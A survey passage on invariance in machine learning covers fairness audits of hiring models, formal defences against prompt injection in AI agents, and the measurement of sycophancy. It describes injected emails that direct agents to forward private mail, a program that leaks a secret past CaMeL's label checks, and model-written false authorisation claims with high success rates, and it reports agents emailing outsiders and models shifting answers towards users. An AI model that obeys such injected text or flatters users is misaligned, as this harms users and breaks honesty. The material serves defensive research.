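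The disagreement is about whether the analyst may choose the causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter assume that they can build "a causal model of our choice". Silva requires the model to describe how people's characteristics really arise, including the link between a person's actual score and the score they would have had in the other group. Silva's reading is the natural one for a claim about what would have happened to someone, and under it equal rates do not imply counterfactual fairness.

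Silva accepts the first half of the argument only for the simplest causal models. Suppose the women applying for a job happen to be younger than the men, and the employer selects on age alone. Changing an applicant's sex would not change their age, so the rule is counterfactually fair, but it selects men and women at different rates. Path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness, which permit sex to have some influence on the decision, do not generally imply equal rates either.

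Rosenblatt and Witter's result still matters to auditors. In the simple models, unequal rates are enough to show that a predictor is not counterfactually fair. If the rates are equal, an auditor can tell whether the predictor is counterfactually fair only by assuming something about ρ that no experiment could check.

### Can anyone switch a person's race?

Issa Kohler-Hausmann and Lily Hu argue that one cannot change a person's race or sex while keeping everything else fixed. Nilforoshan and colleagues, who cite this work, note that an analyst must first specify what it means to change someone's race from white to Black.

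The Berkeley diagram, for example, has an arrow from sex to choice of department, which treats sex as separate from the expectations that steer women towards certain subjects. If those expectations are part of what it means to be a woman in a particular society, sex is not a separate variable that can be switched, and the division into direct and indirect effects no longer has a clear meaning. According to Rosenblatt and Witter, *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* reaches a related conclusion, that some social categories may not allow this kind of manipulation.

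One reply is that an experimenter can change what the decision-maker perceives, by putting a different name on a job application or concealing the applicant's appearance. This doesn't require saying what it would mean for that applicant to have lived as a member of another race. Silva replies more generally that even if race has many aspects and no single intervention can control them all, it does not follow that none of them can be a cause.

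The first reply works well for audits, but changing the name on an application cannot show what the file would have contained if the applicant had grown up in another group. The objection is therefore strongest against the total effect, which depends on what that file would have contained.

### Can the requirement leave everyone worse off?

Nilforoshan and colleagues raise a different objection, about the consequences of enforcing the requirement. They consider a college with limited places. Its decision-makers all want more of its admitted students to graduate, and they all value admitting students from an underrepresented group, but to different degrees. They agree on which applicants are preferable within each group.

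The best policies for such decision-makers set a cut-off for each group and admit everyone above it. A causal fairness condition adds equations that these cut-offs would satisfy only by coincidence. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, for almost every possible distribution of applicants, if a policy satisfies counterfactual or path-specific fairness, there is another feasible policy that all these decision-makers would prefer. In their simulation of 100,000 applicants, dropping the constraint allowed the college to have both more graduates and more students from the underrepresented group.

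In that simulation, counterfactual fairness permits only a lottery in which every applicant has the same chance of admission, whatever their test score. The proof starts with the applicant who has the highest chance. Fairness requires this chance to equal the applicant's average chance over all the scores they might have had as a member of the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does. So if every score was possible, everyone in the other group must also have the maximum chance. The same argument, applied from the other group back to the first, shows that everyone in the first group must have it too.

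The argument depends on how uncertain the counterfactual scores are. If changing an applicant's race always shifted their score by exactly 20 points, the college could set cut-offs 20 points apart and satisfy the requirement without a lottery. Nilforoshan and colleagues think a constant shift would be rare in practice. Silva's counterexample depends on the same unobservable link between actual and counterfactual scores. Adjusting scores by group can be fair to each person when ρ equals 1, but with a weaker link the adjustment can fail, and the requirement may leave little option but a lottery.

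Silva's paper suggests a partial answer, although he does not direct it at this result. He regards counterfactual fairness as a constraint on predictions, and a college can then combine those predictions with other aims, such as a minimum intake from some background. This leaves room for better policies, but the final decisions may no longer be counterfactually fair. The theorem's standard of comparison is also open to question, because its decision-makers care only about which students the college admits. The result therefore does not apply to someone who values equal treatment for its own sake and would choose it even if fewer students graduated.

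Silva recognises that the requirement may harm the people it is meant to help. Suppose a bank knows that customers' prejudice against a business owner makes the business more likely to fail. A bank using a counterfactually fair prediction would not count this against the owner, who might then receive a loan and end up in debt. Silva suggests that governments or charities could share the risk. Without such support, a bank must either penalise the owner for other people's prejudice or make a loan that may harm the owner.

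### What paired résumés show about language models

Auditors of language models mostly avoid these problems by testing something narrower. They swap the name on a résumé and measure how the model responds to that signal of race or sex, which is similar to the direct effect at Berkeley. The signal is imperfect because a name can also suggest a person's income, education or citizenship.

In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which makes widely used recruitment software, must face a class action alleging discrimination against Black, female and older applicants. The same month, Gao, Jiang and Yan published *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of 14 language models. They used about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and created four pairs of applicants for each, or 24,024 pairs per model. The applicants in a pair had the same education,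 work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model processed one application at a time, at temperature zero, and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a telephone interview.

GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, answered yes for White names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names. The gap was 1.6 points in an earlier field experiment with 108 large American employers. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four had no significant gap. Two of the nine results would not remain significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women.

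Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' training methods changed the direction of the bias. This is plausible, but their audit did not test it, and only one of the models dates from before 2024. The results do show that an employer cannot assume a model will have the biases found in human recruiters or in an earlier model.

The gap can also depend on what the auditor asks the model to do. For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five older models to estimate a salary, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. Average estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role. Differences between racial groups varied much more from model to model.

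These versions differed in pronouns and titles such as "Mr." or "Mrs." as well as names, and their descriptions followed stereotypes, with words like "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Keita and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on 300 of the résumés with four of the models, in which they varied the descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. The male-coded descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while the male name, title and pronouns raised it significantly in only four.

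This may explain an apparent conflict over GPT-4o-mini. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured women for interviews by 1.85 points, while Keita and colleagues found that it gave the male versions salaries $899 higher in the ordinary recruiter's role. When the descriptions were held fixed, the male name, title and pronouns had no significant effect on its salary estimates. Whether the remaining difference is unfair depends on whether words such as "decisive" count as evidence about the applicant or as a proxy for sex. The auditor again has to choose which routes from sex to salary are acceptable.

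A small racial gap in such an audit may also mean that the model did not recognise the signal of race. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group from the full profile, the models were right for only 8% of the White versions and 48% of the Native American versions. For the other four groups, the rate was at least 98.5%.

### Why a zero gap is not enough

A name can change individual decisions even when the average gap is zero. In an audit of n pairs, let b be the number in which only the White applicant gets an interview, and c the number in which only the Black applicant does. The average gap is (b − c)/n, which is zero whenever b equals c. The share of pairs with different decisions is (b + c)/n. Invariance for each applicant requires b and c to both be zero.

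Gao and colleagues report both counts, from which one can work out the share of decisions that changed.

| Model | Gap in favour of White names (points) | Only White applicant chosen | Only Black applicant chosen | Pairs with different decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | 871 | 904 | 7.4% |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% |
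| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | 193 | 354 | 2.3% |

GPT-oss-120b has no significant racial gap, but changing an applicant's name changed its decision twice as often as it changed GPT-3.5-turbo's. Gemma-4-31B has a significant gap, but it comes closest of the four models to treating each applicant the same under either name. An auditor who looked only at the gaps would prefer GPT-oss-120b.

*Unfairness scores* measure this second quantity. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes one as the fraction of people whose classification would change if their demographic information were different. Some of the changes in the table may not be responses to race. Two names from the same group might also have produced different decisions, and Gao and colleagues don't report that comparison.

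*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) included a baseline of this kind. Four models wrote 982,656 summaries of résumés, using names associated with eight combinations of race and gender. Each summary had three factual sentences followed by one assessing the applicant's suitability for the job. Two judge models then rated applicants from 1 to 10, using the original résumé, the full summary or only the final sentence.

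When GPT-4o-mini rated the original résumés, some groups scored consistently higher than others. When it saw only the final sentence of summaries written by the Gemma model, these differences disappeared, so a group-level audit would have recorded an improvement. But ratings of the same applicant under different names moved further apart. The highest and lowest of the eight ratings differed by at least two points for 14.0% of applicants, compared with 5.4% when GPT-4o-mini read the résumé. If applicants needed a rating of 6 to pass, swapping names changed the result 8.8% of the time, up from 5.6%.

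Nghiem and colleagues consider this a violation of counterfactual fairness, but they also ran each model twice with the same name and different random seeds, and this baseline complicates their conclusion. Of the cases in which changing the name caused an unusually large change in the wording of the assessment, 72% to 88% were also unstable when the name stayed the same. Much of the variation therefore came from résumés for which the model's assessment was already unstable. If the unstable results were equally likely under every name, the model would satisfy the distributional requirement and fail only the pointwise one.

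In the three open-weight models, large changes were more common when the name changed than when only the seed changed, while for GPT-4o-mini the two rates were similar. An applicant whose résumé is processed only once can lose an interview because of either kind of instability. Nghiem and colleagues propose running each résumé twice under the same name and sending unstable cases to a person for review. This would catch roughly three quarters of the high-risk cases without recording applicants' race or sex.

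## What may untrusted text change in an AI agent's behaviour?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as an email account, by outputting requests that software carries out. An agent invariant to all outside text could not summarise a web page, so a requirement against prompt injection has to specify which part of the agent's behaviour outside text must not change.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. One email comes from an attacker and tells the assistant to forward private mail to an outside address. The invariance requirement could apply to the assistant's output, its actions or only its forbidden actions.

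- **Same output.** The summary must be identical whatever the emails say. This rules out the attack, but also every useful summary.
- **Same actions.** The agent must read the emails and send one message to the manager, whatever the emails say. Only the text of the message may vary. This works here because the user's request determines every step. It fails if the user asks for a calendar event whenever an email proposes a meeting, since the right action then depends on the emails.
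- **No forbidden action.** The emails must not cause the agent to do anything on a list, such as writing to an outsider. The agent may now create the calendar event. But an attacker could also make the summary empty or false without violating the requirement.

Tasks whose steps depend on outside text are common in some kinds of work. Costa and colleagues sorted the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, travel, banking and messaging work. The steps depended on outside text in about 44% of banking tasks and 43% of messaging tasks, compared with 10% of travel tasks and 5% of office tasks.

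### Permitted leakage

Alpay and Alpay's condition is of the "no forbidden action" type. As before, it compares an attacker's text O with a harmless text O₀ and limits the change in the probability of a forbidden event to ε. The two texts must have the same *permitted leakage* L, meaning the information in the untrusted text that the agent may use. In full, the condition, which they call intent-to-execution noninterference, is

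|P(Bad(Y) = 1 | O = A(s, u, π)) − P(Bad(Y) = 1 | O = O₀)| ≤ ε whenever L(O) = L(O₀).

The full version adds four terms:

- s is the developer's standing instructions and u is the user's request. Both are trusted, and both stay the same across the comparison.
- π is the application's policy, which determines what the agent may use and do.
- A is the attacker, who may tailor the text O to the instructions, the request and the policy.
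- Y is the agent's response, including any action it proposes, after any defence has filtered or rewritten the text. Bad(Y) is 1 if the response breaks the policy.

In the email example, Bad could be the event that the agent writes to anyone except the manager, and L could be the project news in the emails. O₀ would contain the same news without the attacker's instruction. If the agent writes to someone other than the manager in 3% of runs with O and never with O₀, it meets the condition only if ε is at least 0.03.

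Dongol avoids specifying L for every task by comparing the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and restrictions but never follows instructions in untrusted text. An agent is *relatively secure* if an attacker can learn from it only what the reference agent would also reveal on some input. If an injected instruction makes the calendar assistant described earlier send the user's availability, the attacker learns nothing extra, because the reference agent would send the same information in reply to an ordinary meeting request. Sending a password-reset code would violate the criterion, because the reference agent never sends the code. The criterion covers only leaks, so an agent that deleted the user's files on an injected instruction would not violate it.

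Alpay and Alpay's own experiments are weak evidence about current agents. They tested only two very small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, with 48 attacked runs for each defence. The forbidden event occurred in 18 runs with no defence and in 21 runs with markers around the untrusted text indicating that it should be treated as data. That difference is too small to show that the markers did harm. A combined defence that deleted forbidden material before it reached the model had no failures, but the test checked for exact strings that the defence had removed.

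### Labels that travel with the data

A system can enforce such a limit without relying on the model to recognise an attack. The usual method is *information-flow control*, which has three steps.

The system first labels each piece of data by its source. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two most common kinds of label, integrity (trusted or untrusted) and confidentiality (public or secret). For example, the user's request is trusted, while an email from a stranger is untrusted.

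Next, the software labels each result according to the labels of its inputs. Anything derived from both a trusted and an untrusted input is labelled untrusted. A confidentiality label can also list permitted readers. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text that draws on both.

Finally, the system checks the labels before each sensitive action. One rule might block a payment if untrusted data influenced the decision to make it. Another might block an email unless every recipient has permission to read its contents.

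Software cannot reliably determine which parts of a prompt influenced a model's response. The cautious approach is to assume that all of them did, but then a single untrusted email makes everything the model writes afterwards untrusted. In the opening example, the agent could no longer send the summary to the manager.

Costa and colleagues measured the effect of label checks on agents using GPT-4o, an older model, without any attacks. Adding the checks to an ordinary agent reduced the share of tasks it completed from 75% to 37% in office work, from 99% to 38% in banking and from 93% to 20% in messaging. The share did not fall for travel tasks, because the policy let many travel tools run after the agent had read untrusted text.

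### Keeping the planner away from the text

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern to reduce this drawback. A privileged model plans the task and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which cannot call tools.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses a version of this pattern. It stores the emails in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The planner calls the quarantined model to produce a summary, which goes into a second variable, and then issues a call to send the manager a message with that variable as its text. The planner therefore chooses the tool and the recipient without seeing the emails. The attacker may still have corrupted the summary, so the actions are invariant to the emails' content, but the message's text is allowed to depend on it.

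For the meeting task, the planner needs some information from the emails. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no and show the planner only that answer. The emails then contribute at most one bit of information to the planner's decision, so a policy may allow the remaining risk.

CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, has the privileged model write a whole program from the user's request. An interpreter runs the program, tracks labels and checks each tool call against the policy. The program can pass untrusted text to a quarantined model and use its answer as data.

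Costa and colleagues report that FIDES, with its checks on, stopped every attack in AgentDojo, whereas 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without checks. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed between 41% and 59% of tasks across the benchmark's four areas, compared with 70% to 99% for the ordinary agent. The gap was smaller with o1, a stronger reasoning model. But the security result depends on accurate labels, and Costa and colleagues labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company would not have a list of the attacks on its own systems to label from.

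FIDES also guarantees less than noninterference. Its property, *explicit secrecy*, requires that for any fixed sequence of steps, changing the secrets does not change anything public. An observer may still learn secrets from which sequence the agent follows. Suppose an agent writes "Please call me" to Anna if a medical test is positive and to Ben if it is negative. The message contains no secret, but its recipient reveals the result. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because full noninterference would in effect forbid any public action after the agent reads something secret.

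### A leak through the branch a program skips

CaMeL tries to track influence through a program's decisions. If a program sends an email only when the user's bank balance exceeds a threshold, CaMeL blocks the email because the decision to send it depends on a secret. But *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that a slightly longer program gets past this check. The idea goes back to 1970s computer security work.

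The program uses two variables, "temp" and "rich", which both start as true and public.

| Step | Balance above the threshold | Balance at or below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| If the balance is above the threshold, set temp to false | temp becomes false and secret | Skipped, so temp stays true and public |
| If temp is true, set rich to false | Skipped, so rich stays true and public | rich becomes false and stays public |
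| If rich is true, send an email | Email sent | No email |

The email goes out exactly when the balance is above the threshold, yet "rich" has a public label in both runs. CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when a secret decision leads the program to change it. When the balance is high, the program skips the line that changes "rich", so the label stays public. One can see the leak only by comparing the two runs.

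Garby and colleagues found another gap outside the interpreter. When a program fails, CaMeL tries again in an ordinary loop that does not track labels. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. Twenty well-chosen attempts could identify a bank balance among about a million possibilities.

Dongol proves that a simplified version of CaMeL's normal mode has a related weakness. The agent's plan sends the attacker either a 1 or a 0, depending on an answer from the quarantined model. Both numbers are public constants and pass the check, but an injected instruction can make the answer depend on the user's private notes. Dongol did not analyse CaMeL's strict mode, which is intended to prevent this leak.

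### What the LLMbda theorem guarantees

Garby and colleagues propose the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents, as an alternative. Every value in a program has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. A program can copy or clear the conversation, so programmers can build a quarantined model when they need one but don't have to use one.

LLMbda prevents leaks like the one in the table by stopping a program when a decision based on a secret would lead it to add a message to a public conversation. Stopping can itself reveal information about the secret, because the program might stop for one value and finish for another. Garby and colleagues' theorem, *termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference*, allows this kind of leak.

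Imagine an observer who can see only data with certain labels. Take two starting points that look identical to the observer, such as two runs in which only the untrusted email differs and the observer sees only trusted data. For each starting point, list the probability of every final result the observer might see. A list may add up to less than 100%, because the program may never finish or a check may stop it. The theorem guarantees that the two lists are compatible, meaning that one could make them identical just by turning some of the unfinished runs into finished ones. If P(y) and Q(y) are the two probabilities of result y, this is equivalent to

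Σ max(P(y), Q(y)) ≤ 1, summed over all results y.

Here is an invented example in which the visible result is a yes or a no.

| | Yes | No | Does not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless email | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Attacker's email | 50% | 40% | 10% |

The larger values in the first and second columns are 60% and 40%. They add up to exactly 100%, so the theorem allows this difference. If the attacker's email instead led to "no" in 45% of runs, the total would be 105%, which the theorem rules out.

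When both programs always finish, the two distributions must be identical. Otherwise, the statistical distance between the visible results is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing, which is 10% in the table. In the extreme case, a program that always finishes for one value of a secret and never finishes for another satisfies the theorem but reveals one bit. LLMbda runs its retry loops inside the tracked language, so a program can't repeat the leak as freely as CaMeL's outer loop allows. But the theorem doesn't limit how often someone may restart the agent.

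The guarantee covers every program in the language, including code that the model writes while the agent is running. It does not depend on how the model reacts to an attack. Garby and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a proof checker, and the proof covers the interpreter that runs the agent. Developers still have to label the sources correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools.

| | CaMeL | FIDES | LLMbda |
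|---|---|---|---|
| How the agent plans | A model writes a program before the agent reads untrusted text | A model chooses tool calls step by step, with untrusted results hidden in variables | The programmer chooses the design |
| Does it track influence through decisions? | Yes, with the gaps described above | Not for secrets | Yes |
| Proved guarantee | None comparable | Explicit secrecy | Termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference |

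### Exceptions, and two successful attacks

Many ordinary tasks require untrusted text to influence a trusted action. LLMbda allows this through an *endorsement* construct, which relabels an untrusted value as trusted. For example, an agent might sort emails into eight fixed categories and put each email's category in the subject line of the reply. If the program endorses only the category, an attacker controls at most three bits of the subject line (log₂ 8) and cannot insert other text. Garby and colleagues also prove that changing a value's integrity label preserves the confidentiality guarantee, so endorsement cannot expose secrets.

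In a test on AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks on an agent written in LLMbda succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. The runs covered 16 tasks, with nine attacks on each, three models and three repetitions. Both successes were with GPT-5.2 and used the same attack on the same task. The user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Endorsing those contents let the payment through.

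Forbidding endorsement blocked this attack but also blocked legitimate payments based on a file. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 75% to 62.5% with the Qwen3.7-plus model and from 65% to 54% with MiMo-v2.5.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the labels than the figure of two in 1,296 suggests. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the plan for the user's task never includes the tool the attack needs, so keeping the planner away from untrusted text is usually enough to stop the attack. Only the other 47 combinations, or 423 runs, seriously test the labels. On those combinations, CaMeL resisted 279 of 282 attacks even with its policy checks switched off. The theorem is therefore a better reason to trust LLMbda than its benchmark score.

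The benchmark suggests that strict checks need not make an agent much less useful. Without attacks, the LLMbda agent completed 65% to 75% of the tasks, while CaMeL completed 67% to 71% with its checks off and 37.5% with them on. The benchmark has only 16 distinct tasks, so each figure has a margin of error of about 20 points or more.

### Models trained to ignore instructions in data

Developers can also train the model to ignore instructions in the material it reads. Meta, for example, trained SecAlign, a version of Llama, to do this using pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Consistency training against jailbreaks is similarly meant to make a model respond the same way with and without an attack. A trained model needs no labels and can read untrusted text while it plans, which avoids much of the inconvenience of information-flow control.

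Alpay and Alpay give a formula that helps to compare the two approaches. Let q be the probability that forbidden material, such as another customer's secret, is still visible to the model after any filtering. Then

P(violation) = q × p_open + (1 − q) × p_closed,

where p_open is the probability of a violation when the material is visible and p_closed is the probability when it is not. Training lowers p_open but leaves q unchanged. Removing the material lowers q, and a separate check on the agent's actions can catch some of the violations that remain.

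A tester can measure p_open only for the attacks they try. Dongol cites work by Nasr and colleagues, who adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences and got past all of them, although most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Dongol's proofs let the attacker choose how the model reacts to any text. Marking untrusted text as data therefore adds no protection in these proofs, because the attacker can choose a model that ignores the marks. Such a proof can include a trained model's resistance to attacks only as an assumption.

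By contrast, Dongol proves that an agent is relatively secure if, as soon as it reads untrusted text, it permanently loses access to every tool an attacker could misuse. The proof covers attackers who can trigger individual tool calls and see the content and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing. However, an agent that loses its email tool this way cannot reply to the email it has just read.

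### When an email should change what the agent does

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) object to the goal of separating instructions from data. Their example is an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. If the approval is real, it should change what the agent does. An agent that ignores all such statements will wrongly withhold some refunds.

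Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply *contextual integrity*, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, to an agent's actions. The theory judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting, including who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns and on what conditions it is shared. For example, a doctor may properly share a patient's diagnosis with another doctor but not with the patient's employer.

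Whether an agent should follow an instruction in a document also depends on what the user asked for. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that contains the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." The agent should treat this sentence as content if the user asked for a summary, but as a legitimate command if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions. A filter that reads only the document cannot distinguish these cases.

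Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested how well models use such context with 4,200 pairs of professional emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause. One version claimed that someone had already authorised the user's assistant to reply, and the other said only that an automated reply would be fine. The user asked the agent either for a summary, in which case it was supposed to send nothing, or for a reply. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent sent an email.

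| User's request | Clause in the email | Llama-3.3-70B | SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise | Neutral | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Summarise | Claims authorisation | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Reply | Neutral | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Reply | Claims authorisation | 97.7% | 99.8% |

SecAlign, which was trained against prompt injection, sent far more unrequested emails than the base model, but the false claim affected it slightly less, as measured by a counterfactual pair. When the user wanted a summary, the claim raised SecAlign's sending rate by 3.1 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for the base model.

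The models differed more in how much the user's request affected them. Asking for a reply instead of a summary raised the base model's sending rate by 44 to 48 points, but SecAlign's by only 12 to 15. A test that varied only the email would have missed this difference. An agent needs to be invariant to some inputs and responsive to others, and a low score for unwanted influence does not show whether it still responds to the user.

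The experiment supports the objection only in part. Every claim of authorisation in the emails was false, so the results do not show how often a defence makes an agent ignore a true one. The test conditions also encouraged the agent to send emails. Its standing instructions were to do so without asking whenever appropriate, and even the neutral emails invited an automatic reply. A polite acknowledgement is a milder failure than sending private mail to an attacker. Neither model sent anything in response to 4,300 human-written injections of a more conventional kind.

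Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also had a language model write false claims and revise them in response to feedback. In 150 scenarios, this raised the success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 from under 1% to 96.7%. The most effective emails fabricated evidence that the user had already given permission.

### Can any agent tell a true approval from a false one?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove a limit on how well an agent can do in such cases. Suppose two situations look identical to the agent, but the approval is real in one and forged in the other. The agent must then pay the refund with the same probability p in both. It wrongly pays the forged request with probability p and wrongly refuses the real one with probability 1 − p. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

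This limit is also about invariance, since an agent cannot respond to a difference it cannot observe. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the proof does not show that such indistinguishable pairs exist in every deployment. If the agent has a trustworthy way to check the approval, it can tell the two situations apart and the limit does not apply.

Defenders of information-flow control can reply that a real approval should matter, but that an email claiming approval isn't enough to establish it. The agent could look up the request in the company's expenses system or verify the department head's digital signature. A rule could then endorse the result of that check, a single yes or no, and leave the rest of the email untrusted. An auditor can find, question and remove this exception because it is an explicit line in a program, whereas a model that has learned when to believe people has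 no comparable line to inspect.

The reply is convincing for payments and other routine decisions with an official record, but less so for a general-purpose assistant, because someone has to foresee each exception. Garby and colleagues' agent lets the planning model write its own endorsements before it sees any untrusted data, and both successful attacks depended on such an endorsement. Their software can restrict these endorsements, but every restriction will rule out some legitimate tasks.

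Asking the user for permission is another kind of exception, and the wording of the request matters. Dongol describes an agent that asks for approval to use the email tool, without tying the approval to a particular message. An injected instruction can make the agent use up that approval on a different message before it sends the one the user wanted. Requiring approval of the exact message prevents this, although an attacker who can measure the timing of the agent's replies may still learn a little from it.

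Labels based on source also fail when the source is trusted but the text is not. Chang et al. give the examples of a malicious colleague and an agent with long-term memory. If the agent saves an attacker's instruction to memory, it may trust the instruction when it reads it in a later session, so the system has to store the label with the text.

A trusted colleague can also pass on a request by mistake. In another of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments, a colleague's email combined a task the agent was allowed to do with a request to write to someone outside the organisation, which it was not allowed to do. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that external messages needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. A check on the email tool could enforce the same rule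 in every run, because it would need only the recipient's address and a record of the user's approval.

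## When does agreeing with the user count as sycophancy?

An agent should follow its user's instructions, but a user's opinion should not usually change what a model reports as true. The invariance definition of sycophancy holds the question fixed, changes only the view that the user states, and measures the shift towards that view:

shift = P(model answers B | question, user says B) − P(model answers B | question).

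In the opening example, the difference is 0.70 − 0.40, or 30 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues ran an early version of the test in 2023. Pres and colleagues describe it as measuring whether answers moved towards users' stated beliefs, and whether feedback became more positive when users hinted at a preference.

Researchers now use the word for much more than this. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. Nearly all the experts (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, but they disagreed about which behaviours qualify. Benchmarks can also rank the same family of models differently. Gemini is the most sycophantic on *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025), which challenges a model's factual answers, but the least sycophantic on *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues,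 2026), which measures how far a model protects the user's self-image when giving advice.

### What should stay fixed

The answer to a factual question should stay the same when the user's opinion changes but the evidence does not. The explanation can vary, since a user with a misconception may need to hear why it is wrong.

A model's assessment of the quality of a poem or business plan should stay the same whether the user loves it or hates it. The tone can be gentler for a nervous author, as long as the model points out the same faults. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) has a grading model compare the feedback given with and without the user's remark, and measures how often the remark made the feedback more positive, excluding ties. A remark with no effect would score about 50%, so a score of zero would be a sign of bias against the user. Syco-bench, a four-part benchmark, includes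 a test that changes whether the model is judging the user's idea or someone else's.

Opinions are harder because some of them should affect the answer. Advice about where to live should take into account that the user loves quiet, but an estimate of how much money a tax will raise should not depend on the user's political party. If the user asks for the model's own view on a political question, the model should give everyone the same view, or the same refusal to take sides.

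A tester can check whether agreement is sycophantic by having users take each side in turn. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) did so with 20 trials per side.

| Topic | Agreement with one side | Agreement with the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Cats or dogs | 100% | 95% |
| Remote work | 100% | 10% |
| Shape of the Earth | 0% | 100% |

Only the first row shows sycophancy, and it is fairly harmless. A tester who tried only the first side of the remote-work question would have seen 100% agreement and might have mistaken a stable opinion for sycophancy.

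Some sycophancy scores penalize agreement even when the user's opinion did not influence the answer. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) counts an answer as sycophantic whenever it matches the user's stated opinion. Its political sample has 159 liberal and 141 conservative user profiles. A model that always gave the liberal answer would be perfectly invariant, but it would match the user 53% of the time and get a "non-sycophantic" score of only 47%. To score 100%, a model would have to contradict every user. On other common scales, zero is the best possible score, and *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) points out that such scales cannot show when a model has begun to move away from the user's view.

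A similar comparison can be made for moral conflicts without deciding who was right. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* describes 1,591 disputes, each told once from each side. A model in its default persona told each party that they were not in the wrong in 24.6% of the disputes. The figure was 40.7% for a softer persona and 19.4% for an objective one. The model may have been correct in some of these cases, since a dispute can arise when neither person is at fault.

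### When the user's opinion is evidence

Strict invariance can be the wrong requirement even for facts. Suppose a model considers B 40% likely to be correct, and the user says the answer is B. Suppose also that users like this one are right 80% of the time, so they endorse B in 80% of the cases where it is correct and in 20% of the cases where it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

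If answer B has a 0.4 probability of being correct before the user speaks, and the user says B with probability 0.8 when it is correct and 0.2 when it is not, then P(B is correct | user says B) = (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 0.73.

If users are right only half the time, the same formula gives 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40, so the remark should change nothing.

A model that moves from 0.40 to 0.70 has therefore moved slightly too little in the first case and 30 points too far in the second. The invariance test measures a 30-point shift in both cases, but only the part of a shift that exceeds what the evidence warrants is unwanted.

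This calculation treats the question as a choice between "B" and "not B". With four options, a mistaken user has three wrong answers to choose from and will name B by mistake less often, so the user's remark is stronger evidence for B. The table shows how likely B is to be correct after the user endorses it, assuming that mistaken users are equally likely to choose each wrong option.

| How often users are right | "B" or "not B" | Four options |
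|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.73 | 0.89 |

A user who is right half the time on four-option questions does twice as well as chance, so the model should give their opinion some weight. In practice, mistaken users tend to choose the same tempting wrong answer, which makes a user's opinion weaker evidence than the right-hand column suggests.

The user's opinion must also give the model new evidence. If the user and the model got the answer from the same unreliable website, their agreement proves little. Saying "I still think it's B" three times gives the model no more evidence than saying it once.

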